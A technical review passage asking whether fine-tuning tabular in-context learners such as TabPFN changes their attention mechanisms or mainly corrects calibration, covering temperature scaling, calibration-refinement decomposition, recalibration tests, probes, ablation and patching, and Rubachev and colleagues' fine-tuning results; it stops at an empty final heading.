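# Fine-tuning in-context learners: changed mechanisms or changed calibration

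## In-context learners, fine-tuning and the two explanations

An in-context learner is a pretrained model that predicts from labelled examples in its input, with its weights fixed. Large language models work this way when a prompt contains a few solved examples. Tabular foundation models also work this way, reading a whole training table as context and predicting the labels of further rows. Users often fine-tune such a model by continuing gradient training on data from the target task, and its scores on that task often rise. Two competing explanations for the rise are that fine-tuning changes how the model computes its answers, and that it leaves the computation roughly as it was and mainly corrects how confident the answers are.

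### Learning from a table without training

Suppose a lender has records of four past loans and one new applicant.

| Income (thousands) | Debt (thousands) | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 5 | yes |
| 48 | 9 | yes |
| 31 | 22 | no |
| 28 | 17 | no |
| 55 | 6 | ? |

A conventional method would fit a model to the four labelled rows and then apply it to the fifth. An in-context learner takes all five rows as input together and returns a probability, say 0.83, that the applicant will repay. Replacing the four past loans with different ones would change the probability but not the network's weights.

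TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network), the model at the centre of most of the tabular work, does this in a single pass through the network. The training recipe comes from Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. A program draws a random prediction task, generates a small dataset from it and hides some of the labels. The network then predicts the hidden labels from the rest of the dataset. Its loss on each one is −log q(y | x, D), where D is the set of labelled rows, x the new row, y its true label and q the network's probability for that label. After many such tasks the network approximates the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution:

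$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D)\,dt$$

Here t is a task, a possible rule that links features to labels. The integral averages the predictions of all possible rules for x, weighting each by how plausible the rule is given the labelled rows. The network learns to approximate the result without computing the integral, because the average loss is lowest when the two agree, as Müller and colleagues prove. On Gaussian processes, where the exact answer is available, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from it.

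Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, applied the recipe at scale to build TabPFN v2. Their generator draws a random causal graph, sends noise through it along edges that hold small neural networks or decision trees, and uses the values at some nodes as features and at one as the label. Each final model trained on about 130 million such tables. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain to statisticians how the method differs from older Bayesian ones. Markov chain Monte Carlo, for example, approximates the predictions for one training table and must start again for the next, whereas TabPFN has learned to map any table and any new row to a prediction.

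The Bayesian reading holds only as far as real tables resemble the synthetic ones. If the lender's table follows a rule that the generator rarely produces, the model might rely on the wrong past loans, or it might rely on the right ones but make overconfident or underconfident predictions.

Language models can also learn from their input, though they aren't built around synthetic tables. For example, given a prompt with three film reviews labelled positive or negative and a fourth with no label, the model supplies the missing label. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024) draws the same contrast that applies to tables, between examples in the prompt, which guide the model without changing its parameters, and fine-tuning, which stores what the model learns in those parameters.

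### Attention

The new row draws on the labelled rows through attention. The network turns the new row into a query vector q, and each labelled row n into a key vector k_n and a value vector v_n. It then computes

$$\alpha_n=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_n/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad o=\sum_n \alpha_n v_n$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The scaled dot product of a query and a key is the attention logit. The softmax, the exponential divided by the sum of exponentials, turns the attention logits into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output o is the average of the values under those weights. If the applicant's attention logits for the four past loans are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the weights come to about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. With 1 as the value of each repaid loan and 0 as that of each default, the output is 0.83.

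The last step of a recent model, TabPFN-3, works much like this. Its developer's report (Prior Labs, *TabPFN-3*, 2026) describes a classification decoder whose values are the labels themselves, so the class probabilities are an attention-weighted average of the labels in the context, averaged again over several parallel attention heads. In the earlier layers, the values are learned vectors with no such plain meaning. A prediction therefore depends both on which rows get weight in the last step and on how the earlier layers represent them.

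TabPFN v2 instead keeps a separate representation for every cell of the table, and each layer applies attention twice. A cell first attends to the other features in its own row and then to the same feature in other rows. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), an interpretability study of the model, calls these steps feature attention and sample attention. Rows without labels can attend to the labelled rows but not to one another. At the end, a small network converts the representation of the missing label into one score per class, as Ye, Liu and Chao describe in *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025). TabPFN-3 dropped the alternating scheme because the computation it requires grows too fast on large tables. It first compresses each row into a single vector and then runs in-context learning on those vectors. The newest release, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), keeps that overall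 design but has 220 million parameters, compared with 7 million in the classification version of v2. A finding about attention between cells in v2 may therefore have no exact counterpart in the current models.

### Logits, temperature and calibration

The final scores of a classifier are its output logits, one per class, and a second softmax turns them into probabilities. Logits of 1.62 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give the applicant's 0.83. Dividing all output logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax makes the probabilities more or less extreme:

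$$P(y_i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With T = 2, the 0.83 becomes 0.69. With T = 0.9, the default that Hollmann and colleagues chose for TabPFN v2, it becomes 0.86. Changing the temperature doesn't change which class is most probable or, in a two-class problem, how applicants rank from safest to riskiest.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 applicants with a predicted repayment probability of 0.83, about 83 should repay. If only 69 do, the model is overconfident about this group, and T = 2 corrects this. The same T applies to every other group, so it works for the whole table only if the model is overconfident in the same way for all of them.

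### What fine-tuning updates

Fine-tuning an in-context learner on a table typically involves hiding the labels of some training rows, having the model predict them from the remaining rows, and adjusting the weights to make the true labels more probable. The tuned model still receives the labelled table as context when it predicts new rows, so the table influences the predictions through both the input and the changed weights.

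Full fine-tuning updates every trainable weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to give W + BA. For a 512 by 512 matrix, which has 262,144 entries, a rank-16 LoRA update trains 16,384 parameters. Partial fine-tuning trains selected parts of the network and freezes the rest. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (Ning, Biloš and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 such choices on TabPFN-3, and their parameter counts for the regression model vary widely.

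| Update | What training changes | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all trainable weights | 58.3 million |
| Query-key | matrices that produce queries and keys | 12.9 million |
| Value-output | matrices that produce values and project their weighted average | 12.9 million |
| LoRA, rank 16 | low-rank additions | 3.51 million |
| SoftScale | the model's existing modules for rescaling queries | 1.03 million |
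| DiagScale | one new multiplier per head and dimension in each attention module | 12,672 |

Within one layer, a query-key update changes which examples count, and a value-output update changes what the model takes from them. But each layer's output feeds into the next, so a changed value in the third layer also alters the queries and keys of the fourth. The choice of trained matrices therefore limits where an explanation can begin but doesn't determine the update's overall effect.

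### The rival explanations

The first explanation is that fine-tuning changes the mechanism, meaning which context examples count or what the model computes from them. Rubachev, Kotelnikov and colleagues (2025) give the best-known version, for TabPFN v2, in *On Finetuning Tabular Foundation Models*. They argue that after fine-tuning, the query-key dot products between test rows and training rows more accurately reflect how similar the rows' labels are, so the model gives more weight to the examples that matter. Prior Labs' fine-tuning guide describes how the method works in nearly the same words.

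Research on pretrained models gives this account some initial plausibility. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tried to predict one late layer's attention weights in TabPFN across 49 datasets. On average, distances between the raw inputs explained 22% of the variance, while distances between the model's representations one layer earlier explained 48%. The measure of similarity between rows that the model uses is therefore largely learned, so further training could refine it. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that strong models develop similar attention patterns even when trained on different datasets, as one would expect if good prediction depended on finding the right rows. Neither result concerns what changes when a user fine-tunes a model.

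The second explanation is that the frozen model already orders the answers correctly, and fine-tuning mainly corrects its confidence. In the loan example, the frozen model would rank the applicants well but give 0.83 where 0.69 was right, and fine-tuning would correct this. Developers already adjust confidence without retraining the model. TabPFN v2 ships with a temperature of 0.9, and Prior Labs offers temperature scaling as optional post-processing for TabPFN-3. *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which covers six models, assesses calibration separately from predictive performance. One can improve while the other gets worse. In one set-up of *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), fine-tuning raised the likelihood of consumers' actual choices but lowered the share of correct top guesses. A temperature adjustment could have produced the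 higher likelihood but not the fall in correct guesses, since it never changes the top guess.

Because of that limit, the two claims can be tested against each other. Suppose the applicant in the example is actually very likely to default. No temperature can take 0.83 below one half, so if fine-tuning lowers it to 0.17, something other than a single temperature has changed. A shift of attention towards the two past defaults would be enough, since changing the attention logits from 2, 1, 0 and 0 to 0, 0, 1 and 2 gives 0.17.

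The reverse inference is weaker, because evidence that fine-tuning altered the attention weights does not by itself refute the second explanation. For example, doubling all four of the original attention logits changes the attention weights, but the model gives the same answer for this applicant with more confidence, as the prediction moves from 0.83 to 0.97.

One position from language-model research falls between the two explanations. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. Part of their evidence is that a capability that seemed lost returns after only a few more gradient steps on a task that needs it. Like the second explanation, this leaves most of the frozen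 model's computation in place, but a wrapper, unlike a temperature, can change which answer the model ranks highest.

Both explanations can also hold at once. The training loss penalises misplaced confidence as well as wrong ordering. Rescaling the outputs can remove only part of this loss, but gradient descent will reduce either part where it can. A benchmark gain may therefore mix the two effects in proportions that vary between datasets. A third possible explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model's implicit estimate of which task produced the examples, the p(t | D) in the Bayesian formula.

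If most of the gain from fine-tuning in some application comes from better-calibrated confidence, a user who cares about probabilities can get most of it by fitting a single parameter, the temperature. A user who cares only about the top answer has little reason to train at all. Fitting a temperature takes some held-out labels and very little computation, and the same frozen model can still be used for every other table. Fine-tuning needs a GPU, and according to the Prior Labs guide, the risk of overfitting often outweighs the benefit on tables with fewer than about 1,000 rows.

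The answer also determines whether an explanation of the frozen model still applies after fine-tuning. If only the confidence has changed, an explanation of which past loans drove a prediction still holds, and only the final probability needs correcting. If attention has changed, that explanation describes only the model before tuning, and the tuned weights need a new analysis. Even a new analysis of attention could be incomplete. According to the discrete-choice study, fine-tuning puts information about the whole population into the weights before the model makes any prediction, and a list of influential context rows leaves that information out.

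## Tests that separate output scaling from changed computation

Fine-tuning can lower a model's loss by making its predictions distinguish cases better or by correcting their confidence. Common loss functions split exactly into one term for each, and a user can estimate both terms from predictions and labels alone. These estimates are enough to tell whether output scaling could explain a gain, but finding out what changed inside the model requires other experiments, which have their own limits.

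### Calibration error and refinement error

The split holds for proper losses. A loss is proper if predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected value. Log loss, which TabPFN minimises in training, is proper. So is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. Let f(X) be the model's predicted probabilities and C the actual frequency of each class among all cases with the same prediction. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, start from a decomposition long familiar to forecasters:

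$$\mathrm{Risk}(f)=\mathbb E\big[d(f(X),C)\big]+\mathbb E\big[e(C)\big]$$

Risk is the expected loss. The term with d is the calibration error, which measures how far predictions are from actual frequencies. The term with e is the refinement error, the loss that would remain if the model predicted C. For log loss, d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and e is the entropy.

Suppose a frozen model predicts a repayment probability of 0.83 for each of 100 loan applicants and 0.17 for each of another 100. In the first group 69 repay, and in the second 31 do. The model's log loss is 0.678. Calibration error accounts for 0.059 of this, because the model predicted 0.83 where the frequency was 0.69 and 0.17 where it was 0.31. The other 0.619 is refinement error, which equals the entropy of an event with probability 0.69.

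Berta and colleagues prove that both terms can also be written as the result of an optimisation over the output:

$$\text{refinement error}=\min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g\circ f),\qquad \text{calibration error}=\mathrm{Risk}(f)-\min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g\circ f)$$

Here g can be any measurable function that turns one set of class probabilities into another. The best g replaces each prediction with C. In the loan example, this g maps 0.83 to 0.69 and 0.17 to 0.31, and a temperature of 2 happens to do the same.

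No g can give different predictions to two applicants who both received 0.83 from the frozen model. Suppose the tuned model splits that group into 50 applicants at 0.90, of whom 45 repay, and 50 at 0.48, of whom 24 repay. The group's loss falls to 0.509, while no transformation of the frozen output could bring it below 0.619. Refinement error falls because the tuned predictions contain information about who repays that the frozen predictions lacked.

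Refinement differs slightly from ranking. A model that ranked every applicant backwards would have the same refinement error if its ranking were reversed, because g may reverse the order. Many researchers still measure refinement by ranking. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, use the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than an incorrect one. They warn that a single proper score can conceal whether calibration or refinement improved. In one case, label smoothing (training on softened labels) lowered the expected calibration error from 4.80 to 3.93, but their ranking measure fell from 90% to 78%.

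Expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, is a poor substitute for the decomposition. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to lower it without making confidence more informative. Suppose a tumour classifier's "malignant" predictions are right 70% of the time and its "benign" predictions 80% of the time. Giving every malignant prediction a confidence of 0.7 and every benign one 0.8 produces a good calibration score, but the confidence no longer distinguishes a doubtful malignant case from a clear one. A fall in expected calibration error after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show how much of the gain in log loss came from calibration.

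### The recalibration test

We can turn the formula for refinement error into a test by fitting one recalibration function for the frozen model and another for the tuned model on held-out labelled rows, applying each to a separate test set, and comparing the losses before and after recalibration. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| | Loss as predicted | Loss after recalibration | Removed by recalibration |
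|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.040 |
| Tuned model | 0.470 | 0.465 | 0.005 |
| Gain from fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.035 |

Fine-tuning improved the loss by 0.050, but the improvement is only 0.015 when both models are recalibrated. Scaling the frozen model's outputs could have achieved the other 0.035, or 70% of the gain. Recalibrating only the frozen model would compare its loss of 0.480 with the tuned model's 0.470 and give an improvement of 0.010, which is too low because the tuned model still has some calibration error.

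In theory g can be any function. In practice a free choice of g would fit the noise in a finite validation set, so the user has to restrict it, and the restriction biases the estimate. A family of functions that is too narrow leaves some calibration error in place, and the test counts it as refinement. Berta and colleagues recommend temperature scaling for neural networks because it has one parameter and hardly overfits. For two classes, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, write it as

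$$g_\alpha(s)=\sigma\big(\alpha\,\sigma^{-1}(s)\big),\qquad \alpha=1/T>0$$

where s is the predicted probability and σ the sigmoid function. The function is strictly increasing, so distinct predictions stay distinct and the refinement error stays the same. Any improvement in expected log loss from this step is therefore an improvement in calibration. Plaud and colleagues also show how to fit α when a service hides its probabilities, using one query per example that reveals only whether the probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The resulting estimates are noisier, but this makes the test possible in principle for some language models behind a restricted interface.

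Rescaling with a single temperature can miss some calibration errors. Suppose the frozen model overestimates repayment for everyone in the lender's table, and fine-tuning corrects this by lowering every output logit by the same amount. Temperature can't undo a constant shift, so the test would count this correction as a refinement gain. Adding an intercept to g, which gives it two parameters, fixes the problem. Berta and colleagues find that, in their theoretical model, the intercept is needed unless the classes are balanced and centred. Isotonic regression is more flexible still because it can fit any increasing function, but it overfits more easily on small samples. If the gain that remains after temperature scaling shrinks substantially under either of these more flexible methods, part of it was probably calibration.

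An in-context learner's context includes labels, so the rows used for recalibration have to stay out of both the context and the fine-tuning data. Both models should also receive the same context rows and the same number of preprocessing variants. Ning and colleagues found that averaging two variants of the table instead of the default eight raised TabPFN-3's error by 1.68%, whereas full fine-tuning lowered it by 0.64% on average. Comparing models with different numbers of variants could therefore reverse the sign of the result.

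The answer also depends on when fine-tuning stops. When Berta and colleagues trained an image classifier, its calibration and refinement errors reached their minima at different epochs. Stopping at the lowest validation loss gives a compromise between the two. A checkpoint from a few epochs later might have a larger refinement gain and worse calibration, so the test result applies to a particular checkpoint, not to fine-tuning in general. They also compared ways of choosing the checkpoint on 196 tabular datasets, using boosted trees and two kinds of neural network trained from scratch. Choosing by the loss after temperature scaling helped on most of the datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but the results were noisier on small ones. The recalibration test has the same problem, so a gain of 0.015 that remains after recalibration may be due to chance if the test set has only a few hundred rows.

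### Which metrics a temperature can move

Some metrics already rule out a single temperature as the explanation, so a user can sometimes skip the recalibration step.

| Metric | Can one positive temperature change it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | No, the highest score stays highest |
| ROC AUC, two classes | No, the order of the rows stays the same |
| ROC AUC, one class against several others | Yes |
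| Log loss and Brier score | Yes |
| RMSE, when the prediction is the mean of a binned distribution | Yes |

ROC AUC for two classes is the probability that a randomly chosen positive row has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so applying an increasing function to the output, such as adding an intercept, does not change it. An intercept can change accuracy, because lowering every logit by the same amount can move the predicted probabilities of borderline rows below one half. A rise in AUC is therefore stronger evidence against output scaling than a rise in accuracy.

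With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change how rows rank by their probability for a given class. Suppose one row has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another has 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The first row ranks higher for class 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the second row ranks higher, because its probability for class 1 rises to 0.57, while the first row's rises only to 0.51 because class 2 is almost as probable.

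Output scaling alone can also improve or worsen the root mean squared error (RMSE) on a skewed regression target if the model predicts a probability for each of many bins of the target and reports the mean as its prediction. For example, with bins centred on 10, 20 and 60 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the mean is 18. A temperature of 2 moves probability towards the distant bin and raises the mean to 23.

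TabArena, the 51-dataset benchmark that Ning and colleagues use, contains all three situations. It scores 30 two-class datasets by ROC AUC, 8 multiclass datasets by log loss and 13 regression datasets by RMSE. A single temperature on the final prediction could not improve the score on the two-class datasets, but it could on the other 21.

Averaging can break this invariance. By default, TabPFN-3 averages predictions from eight views of the table, which differ in preprocessing and feature order. Suppose there are two views. One applicant gets 0.99 and 0.40, for an average of 0.695, and another gets 0.70 twice, so the second ranks slightly higher. If a temperature of 2 is applied to each view before averaging, the averages become 0.68 and 0.60, and the order reverses. A view's confidence affects how much it contributes to the average, so rescaling every view in the same way still changes their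 relative influence. AUC is guaranteed to stay the same only if the temperature is applied to the averaged prediction.

### Attention temperature is not output scaling

Fine-tuning may also sharpen or flatten attention, and it is tempting to treat this as another form of confidence correction. A small example shows why the two differ. Suppose the context contains one row of class 1 with an attention logit of 2.0 and three rows of class 0 with attention logits of 1.2 each, and that the prediction is the attention-weighted average of the labels, as in a single head of TabPFN-3's classification decoder. Class 1 gets a probability of

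$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+3e^{1.2}}\approx 0.43$$

so the model predicts class 0. Doubling all four attention logits raises the probability of class 1 to 0.62 and flips the decision. Doubling the output logit instead lowers it to 0.35. The two operations have the same factor but push the prediction in opposite directions.

Writing β for the factor makes the reason visible. The odds of class 1 against class 0 are

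$$\text{attention logits}\times\beta:\ \frac{e^{0.8\beta}}{3},\qquad \text{output logit}\times\beta:\ \left(\frac{e^{0.8}}{3}\right)^{\beta}$$

Attention temperature acts on each row before the model adds up the rows of a class, so sharpening attention increases the closest row's advantage while the count of three stays fixed. The odds start at 0.74 and pass 1 once β exceeds about 1.37. Output scaling acts after the addition and raises the odds to a positive power, so they stay below 1. Sharpening attention is more like using fewer neighbours in a nearest-neighbour method, because it changes how much the three moderately similar rows count against the one very similar row.

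On other inputs, the two changes have almost the same effect. For the loan applicant with attention logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, halving the attention logits takes the probability from 0.83 to 0.69, and so does halving the output logit. Telling the changes apart requires inputs on which their effects differ, such as those where one close row has a different label from several more distant ones. This comparison applies only to attention in the last step. In an earlier layer, sharper attention changes the representations that all later layers use, and no simple formula links it to the final odds.

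The modules that rescale queries in TabPFN-3 make a similar adjustment, using learned factors that depend partly on the number of rows in the context. *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) changed only the row count used in this calculation and kept the underlying queries and keys fixed. The average entropy of the attention over measurement sites rose from 2.147 to 2.305, so attention became flatter although the data had not changed. This is another reason to give the frozen and tuned models contexts of the same size. The factors also differ between dimensions of the query, so training them is not necessarily equivalent to changing a single temperature either. Ning and colleagues test separately whether it is.

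### Why a gain does not reveal its location

A refinement gain rules out output scaling as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that attention changed. A retrained last layer can produce one too. Berta and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with weight vector w on two Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ. If w* is the best weight vector, two numbers describe the classifier:

$$\text{confidence}=\lVert w\rVert_\Sigma,\qquad \text{expertise}=\frac{\langle w,w^*\rangle_\Sigma}{\lVert w\rVert_\Sigma}$$

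Refinement error depends only on expertise, which measures how well the direction of w matches that of w*. Calibration error is zero when confidence equals expertise. Changing the length of w is temperature scaling and doesn't affect refinement error, but changing its direction can raise or lower that error. If the classifier's inputs are the final features of a frozen network, retraining w can separate the classes better without changing any earlier layer, including the attention layers. This is possible because the frozen features already contained information that the old last layer didn't use.

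This doesn't seem to account for much in TabPFN-3. When Ning and colleagues trained only the decoder and output head, the average error fell by just 0.07%, with an interval that reached zero, compared with 0.64% for full fine-tuning. The features just before the output may contain little unused information, or training the head alone may overfit before finding it.

A calibration gain doesn't establish that fine-tuning only rescaled the outputs. If the frozen model's loss after recalibration matches the tuned model's, output scaling would have been enough, but fine-tuning may have reached the same result another way. In the loan example, flatter attention gave the applicant the same 0.69 as a temperature of 2. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes language models in which one component writes an answer directly to the output and another reads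 that signal and strengthens or partly cancels it. Training the second component would change the model's confidence by changing its internal computation. A model could also switch to different context rows that happen to support the same predictions, in which case its computation would change without any gain.

The recalibration test therefore shows what information the output contains. Claims about mechanism need evidence from inside the model, which researchers have mainly gathered with probes, ablations and patching.

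### Probes, ablations and patching

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Suppose a probe recovers an applicant's ratio of debt to income from layer 6 with 80% accuracy in the frozen model and 95% in the tuned one. The ratio has become easier to recover from that layer, but the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes probing as evidence of association, which leaves open the possibility that an earlier layer encodes something else that drives both the activations and the model's prediction. The ratio may also be a by-product of income and debt that no later step uses.

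In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's activation with zeros, its average, or its value from a different input, and measures how much performance drops. If ablating an attention head raises the loss, the model relied on that head for those inputs. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because another component may have taken over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. If the effect of ablating a head shrinks after fine-tuning, the head may matter less, or it may do the same job as before but now have a better substitute.

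Activation patching usually works in the opposite direction. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one, copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how much of the clean prediction returns:

$$\text{restoration}=\frac{\hat y_{\text{patched}}-\hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}{\hat y_{\text{clean}}-\hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score near 1 means that this activation is enough to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising and contrast it with noising, in which the researcher copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on it. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a later step approves a loan only if one head finds a match on income and another finds one on debt. Restoring either head alone doesn't restore the prediction,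 but disrupting either head changes it. If a match from either head is enough for approval, restoring one head restores the prediction and disrupting only one has no effect.

Such disagreements occur in tabular models. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined the three heads that carry attention between features in the regression version of TabPFN-2.5, using a synthetic task where the target is a·b + c. For one head, ablation did the most damage at layer 0, but patching restored the most at layer 6, so it would be misleading to assign its function to a single layer. Another head attended just as selectively at layer 0 (both had a normalised entropy of 0.22), but ablating it there had almost no effect. If a fine-tuning study looks only at attention maps and finds that they became more concentrated, that change may therefore not matter to the prediction.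 Gupta and colleagues studied only two synthetic datasets and a frozen model, so their results for these layers may not generalise.

Patching can also fail. When Gupta and colleagues copied an entire layer's clean activations, the prediction recovered almost completely at every layer, which did little to show where the computation happens. On their second task, which had 50 features, copying the clean activations of single heads at late layers sometimes moved the prediction further from the clean one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this kind of incompatibility between a clean activation and its corrupted surroundings among the main reasons to combine patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated states. Results also depend on what the corruption changed. If the clean and corrupted tables differ only in the applicant's income, patching can find components that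 handle income but will miss those that handle debt.

In comparisons before and after fine-tuning, the choice of metric can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose the clean prediction is 0.99, the corrupted one 0.50 and the patched one 0.88. Measured in probabilities, restoration is 0.78. If fine-tuning only applied a temperature of 2 to the output, the three predictions would become 0.91, 0.50 and 0.73, and restoration would drop to 0.56. A researcher could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had weakened the component. Measured in output logits, restoration is 0.43 in both cases, because the temperature divides the numerator and the denominator alike. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because the same change of 2 in a logit can move a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on where it starts.

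Researchers disagree about how much these interventions prove. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether activations are necessary. Joshi and colleagues accept it as a useful practical step but hold that necessity for a particular input is a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed when the component changes. In their pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method supported. A typical mistake is to conclude from "changing this component restores the behaviour" that "this component is the mechanism". For fine-tuning, the weaker statement is often enough. Users can check whether an old explanation still applies by testing whether the same interventions have the same effects in the tuned model, without proving that no other explanation exists.

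### Training one component at a time

If training only the query and key matrices gives as large a gain as full fine-tuning, then changing those matrices is sufficient for a gain of that size. Full fine-tuning may still work by changing other weights, because gradient descent adjusts whichever weights are trainable, and different weights can correct the same error.

The sweep by Ning and colleagues shows how many routes there are in TabPFN-3.

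| Trained part | Average change in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | −0.64% | −1.07% to −0.26% |
| Middle three blocks of the in-context stage | −0.60% | −1.08% to −0.19% |
| Query and key matrices | −0.54% | −0.95% to −0.16% |
| Value and output matrices | −0.38% | −0.68% to −0.12% |
| Feed-forward layers only | −0.37% | −0.66% to −0.11% |
| All attention sublayers | −0.33% | −0.61% to −0.09% |

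The feed-forward layers are the small networks that process each representation separately between attention steps. Training them alone leaves every attention matrix at its pretrained value and still gives more than half of the full gain. The reasoning used to credit queries and keys would therefore apply to the feed-forward layers too. The intervals also overlap too much to support a firm ranking.

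The "all attention" setting includes the query and key matrices, yet it gained less than training those matrices alone. Training more weights can't make the best reachable solution worse, so the difference must come from the training process, through the learning rate, overfitting, or choosing a checkpoint on limited validation data. A small gain from training only one component therefore doesn't show that the component is unimportant, and a large gain may partly reflect how easy its weights are to train.

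To learn what full fine-tuning did, a researcher has to start from the fully tuned model. They can reset one group of weights to its pretrained values and measure how much of the gain is lost, which tests whether the tuned model needs that change. They can also insert only those tuned weights into the frozen model to test whether the change is enough to produce the gain. Some language-model studies instead patch activations between the two models, which tests the computation in the same way. If the groups of weights interact, their separate effects won't add up to the total gain. For example, a change in the third layer may help only with a matching change in the fourth.

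### Several accounts of the same behaviour

Even a careful combination of these experiments may fit more than one account. In a trivial case, doubling every query and halving every key leaves all the attention logits unchanged, so two models can have very different weights and compute exactly the same thing. How far the weights move during fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of a changed mechanism.

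The problem is not limited to such symmetries. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit allowed more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed causal tests of whether the network implements them. The paper concludes that standard criteria for a mechanistic explanation do not pick out a unique one. Requiring more kinds of evidence leaves fewer candidate explanations. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a strong case for a circuit requires that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it and the effects carry over to new examples.

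If researchers search for a circuit in the frozen model and again in the tuned model, the results may differ only because the second search found another circuit that was already adequate before fine-tuning. Repeating the search on the frozen model with different samples and random seeds measures how much the result varies without fine-tuning. The difference between the frozen and tuned circuits is evidence of a changed mechanism only to the extent that it exceeds this variation.

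## Attention in TabPFNv2 before and after fine-tuning

The main evidence that fine-tuning changes which examples an in-context learner uses comes from Rubachev and colleagues, who compared the attention weights in TabPFN v2's last layer before and after fine-tuning. The tuned weights look better, which could be why the tuned model predicts better. However, sharpening the frozen model's attention weights might have had the same effect, and the prediction may not depend much on attention in the last layer.

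### Gains from full and partial fine-tuning

The main experiments use 21 public datasets, 9 for binary classification and 12 for regression, with 1,787 to 34,521 training rows. Rubachev and colleagues chose datasets small enough for the model to process whole on a single 80 GB GPU. With the whole table in context, the frozen and tuned models have the same rows to attend to, so any difference between them comes from the weights. Some earlier work on the first TabPFN did not isolate the effect of the weights. In *Retrieval & fine-tuning for in-context tabular models*, Thomas, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave each test row its nearest neighbours as context and also updated the model's weights, so a better result could come from the search, the new weights or both.

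On average, the frozen model beat a tuned baseline network by 1.15%. Full fine-tuning raised this margin to 3.17%, compared with 2.35% for XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree method. But fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 0.811 to 0.798 on a dataset for predicting which customers will buy an upgrade. It helped on most of eight further datasets whose data shift over time, but on Sberbank Housing it raised the average error in all five subsamples, in one case from 0.302 to 0.355.

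Several partial methods performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning. The table shows averages over several seeds for the six datasets that Rubachev and colleagues also use to study attention. The first four columns give root mean squared error, where lower is better, and the last two give accuracy.

| Trained part | California | House | Diamond | Pol | Adult | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
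| None (frozen) | 0.399 | 3.110 | 0.137 | 4.82 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Embeddings, normalisation, output head | 0.388 | 3.075 | 0.132 | 2.83 | 0.871 | 0.861 |
| Last layers | 0.390 | 2.983 | 0.130 | 2.83 | 0.870 | 0.863 |
| LoRA | 0.384 | 2.990 | 0.130 | 2.60 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| All weights | 0.382 | 2.992 | 0.128 | 2.64 | 0.871 | 0.865 |

Rubachev and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning as the most practical choice for speed and accuracy, but the second row of the table is more relevant to mechanism. The method in that row leaves every attention matrix at its pretrained value and still achieves 91% of the full gain on Pol and 96% on Adult, though only 30% on House. The queries and keys can still change, because the changed embeddings give the fixed matrices different inputs. Even if better attention explains the gain on Pol, most of that gain doesn't require training the weights that produce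 attention.

A change in a single output temperature cannot explain the accuracy gain on Adult. Output scaling could in principle lower the error on the regression datasets. It seems an unlikely explanation for the 45% drop in error on Pol, but Rubachev and colleagues analyzed attention and did not run the recalibration test that would settle this.

### Predicting with the attention weights alone

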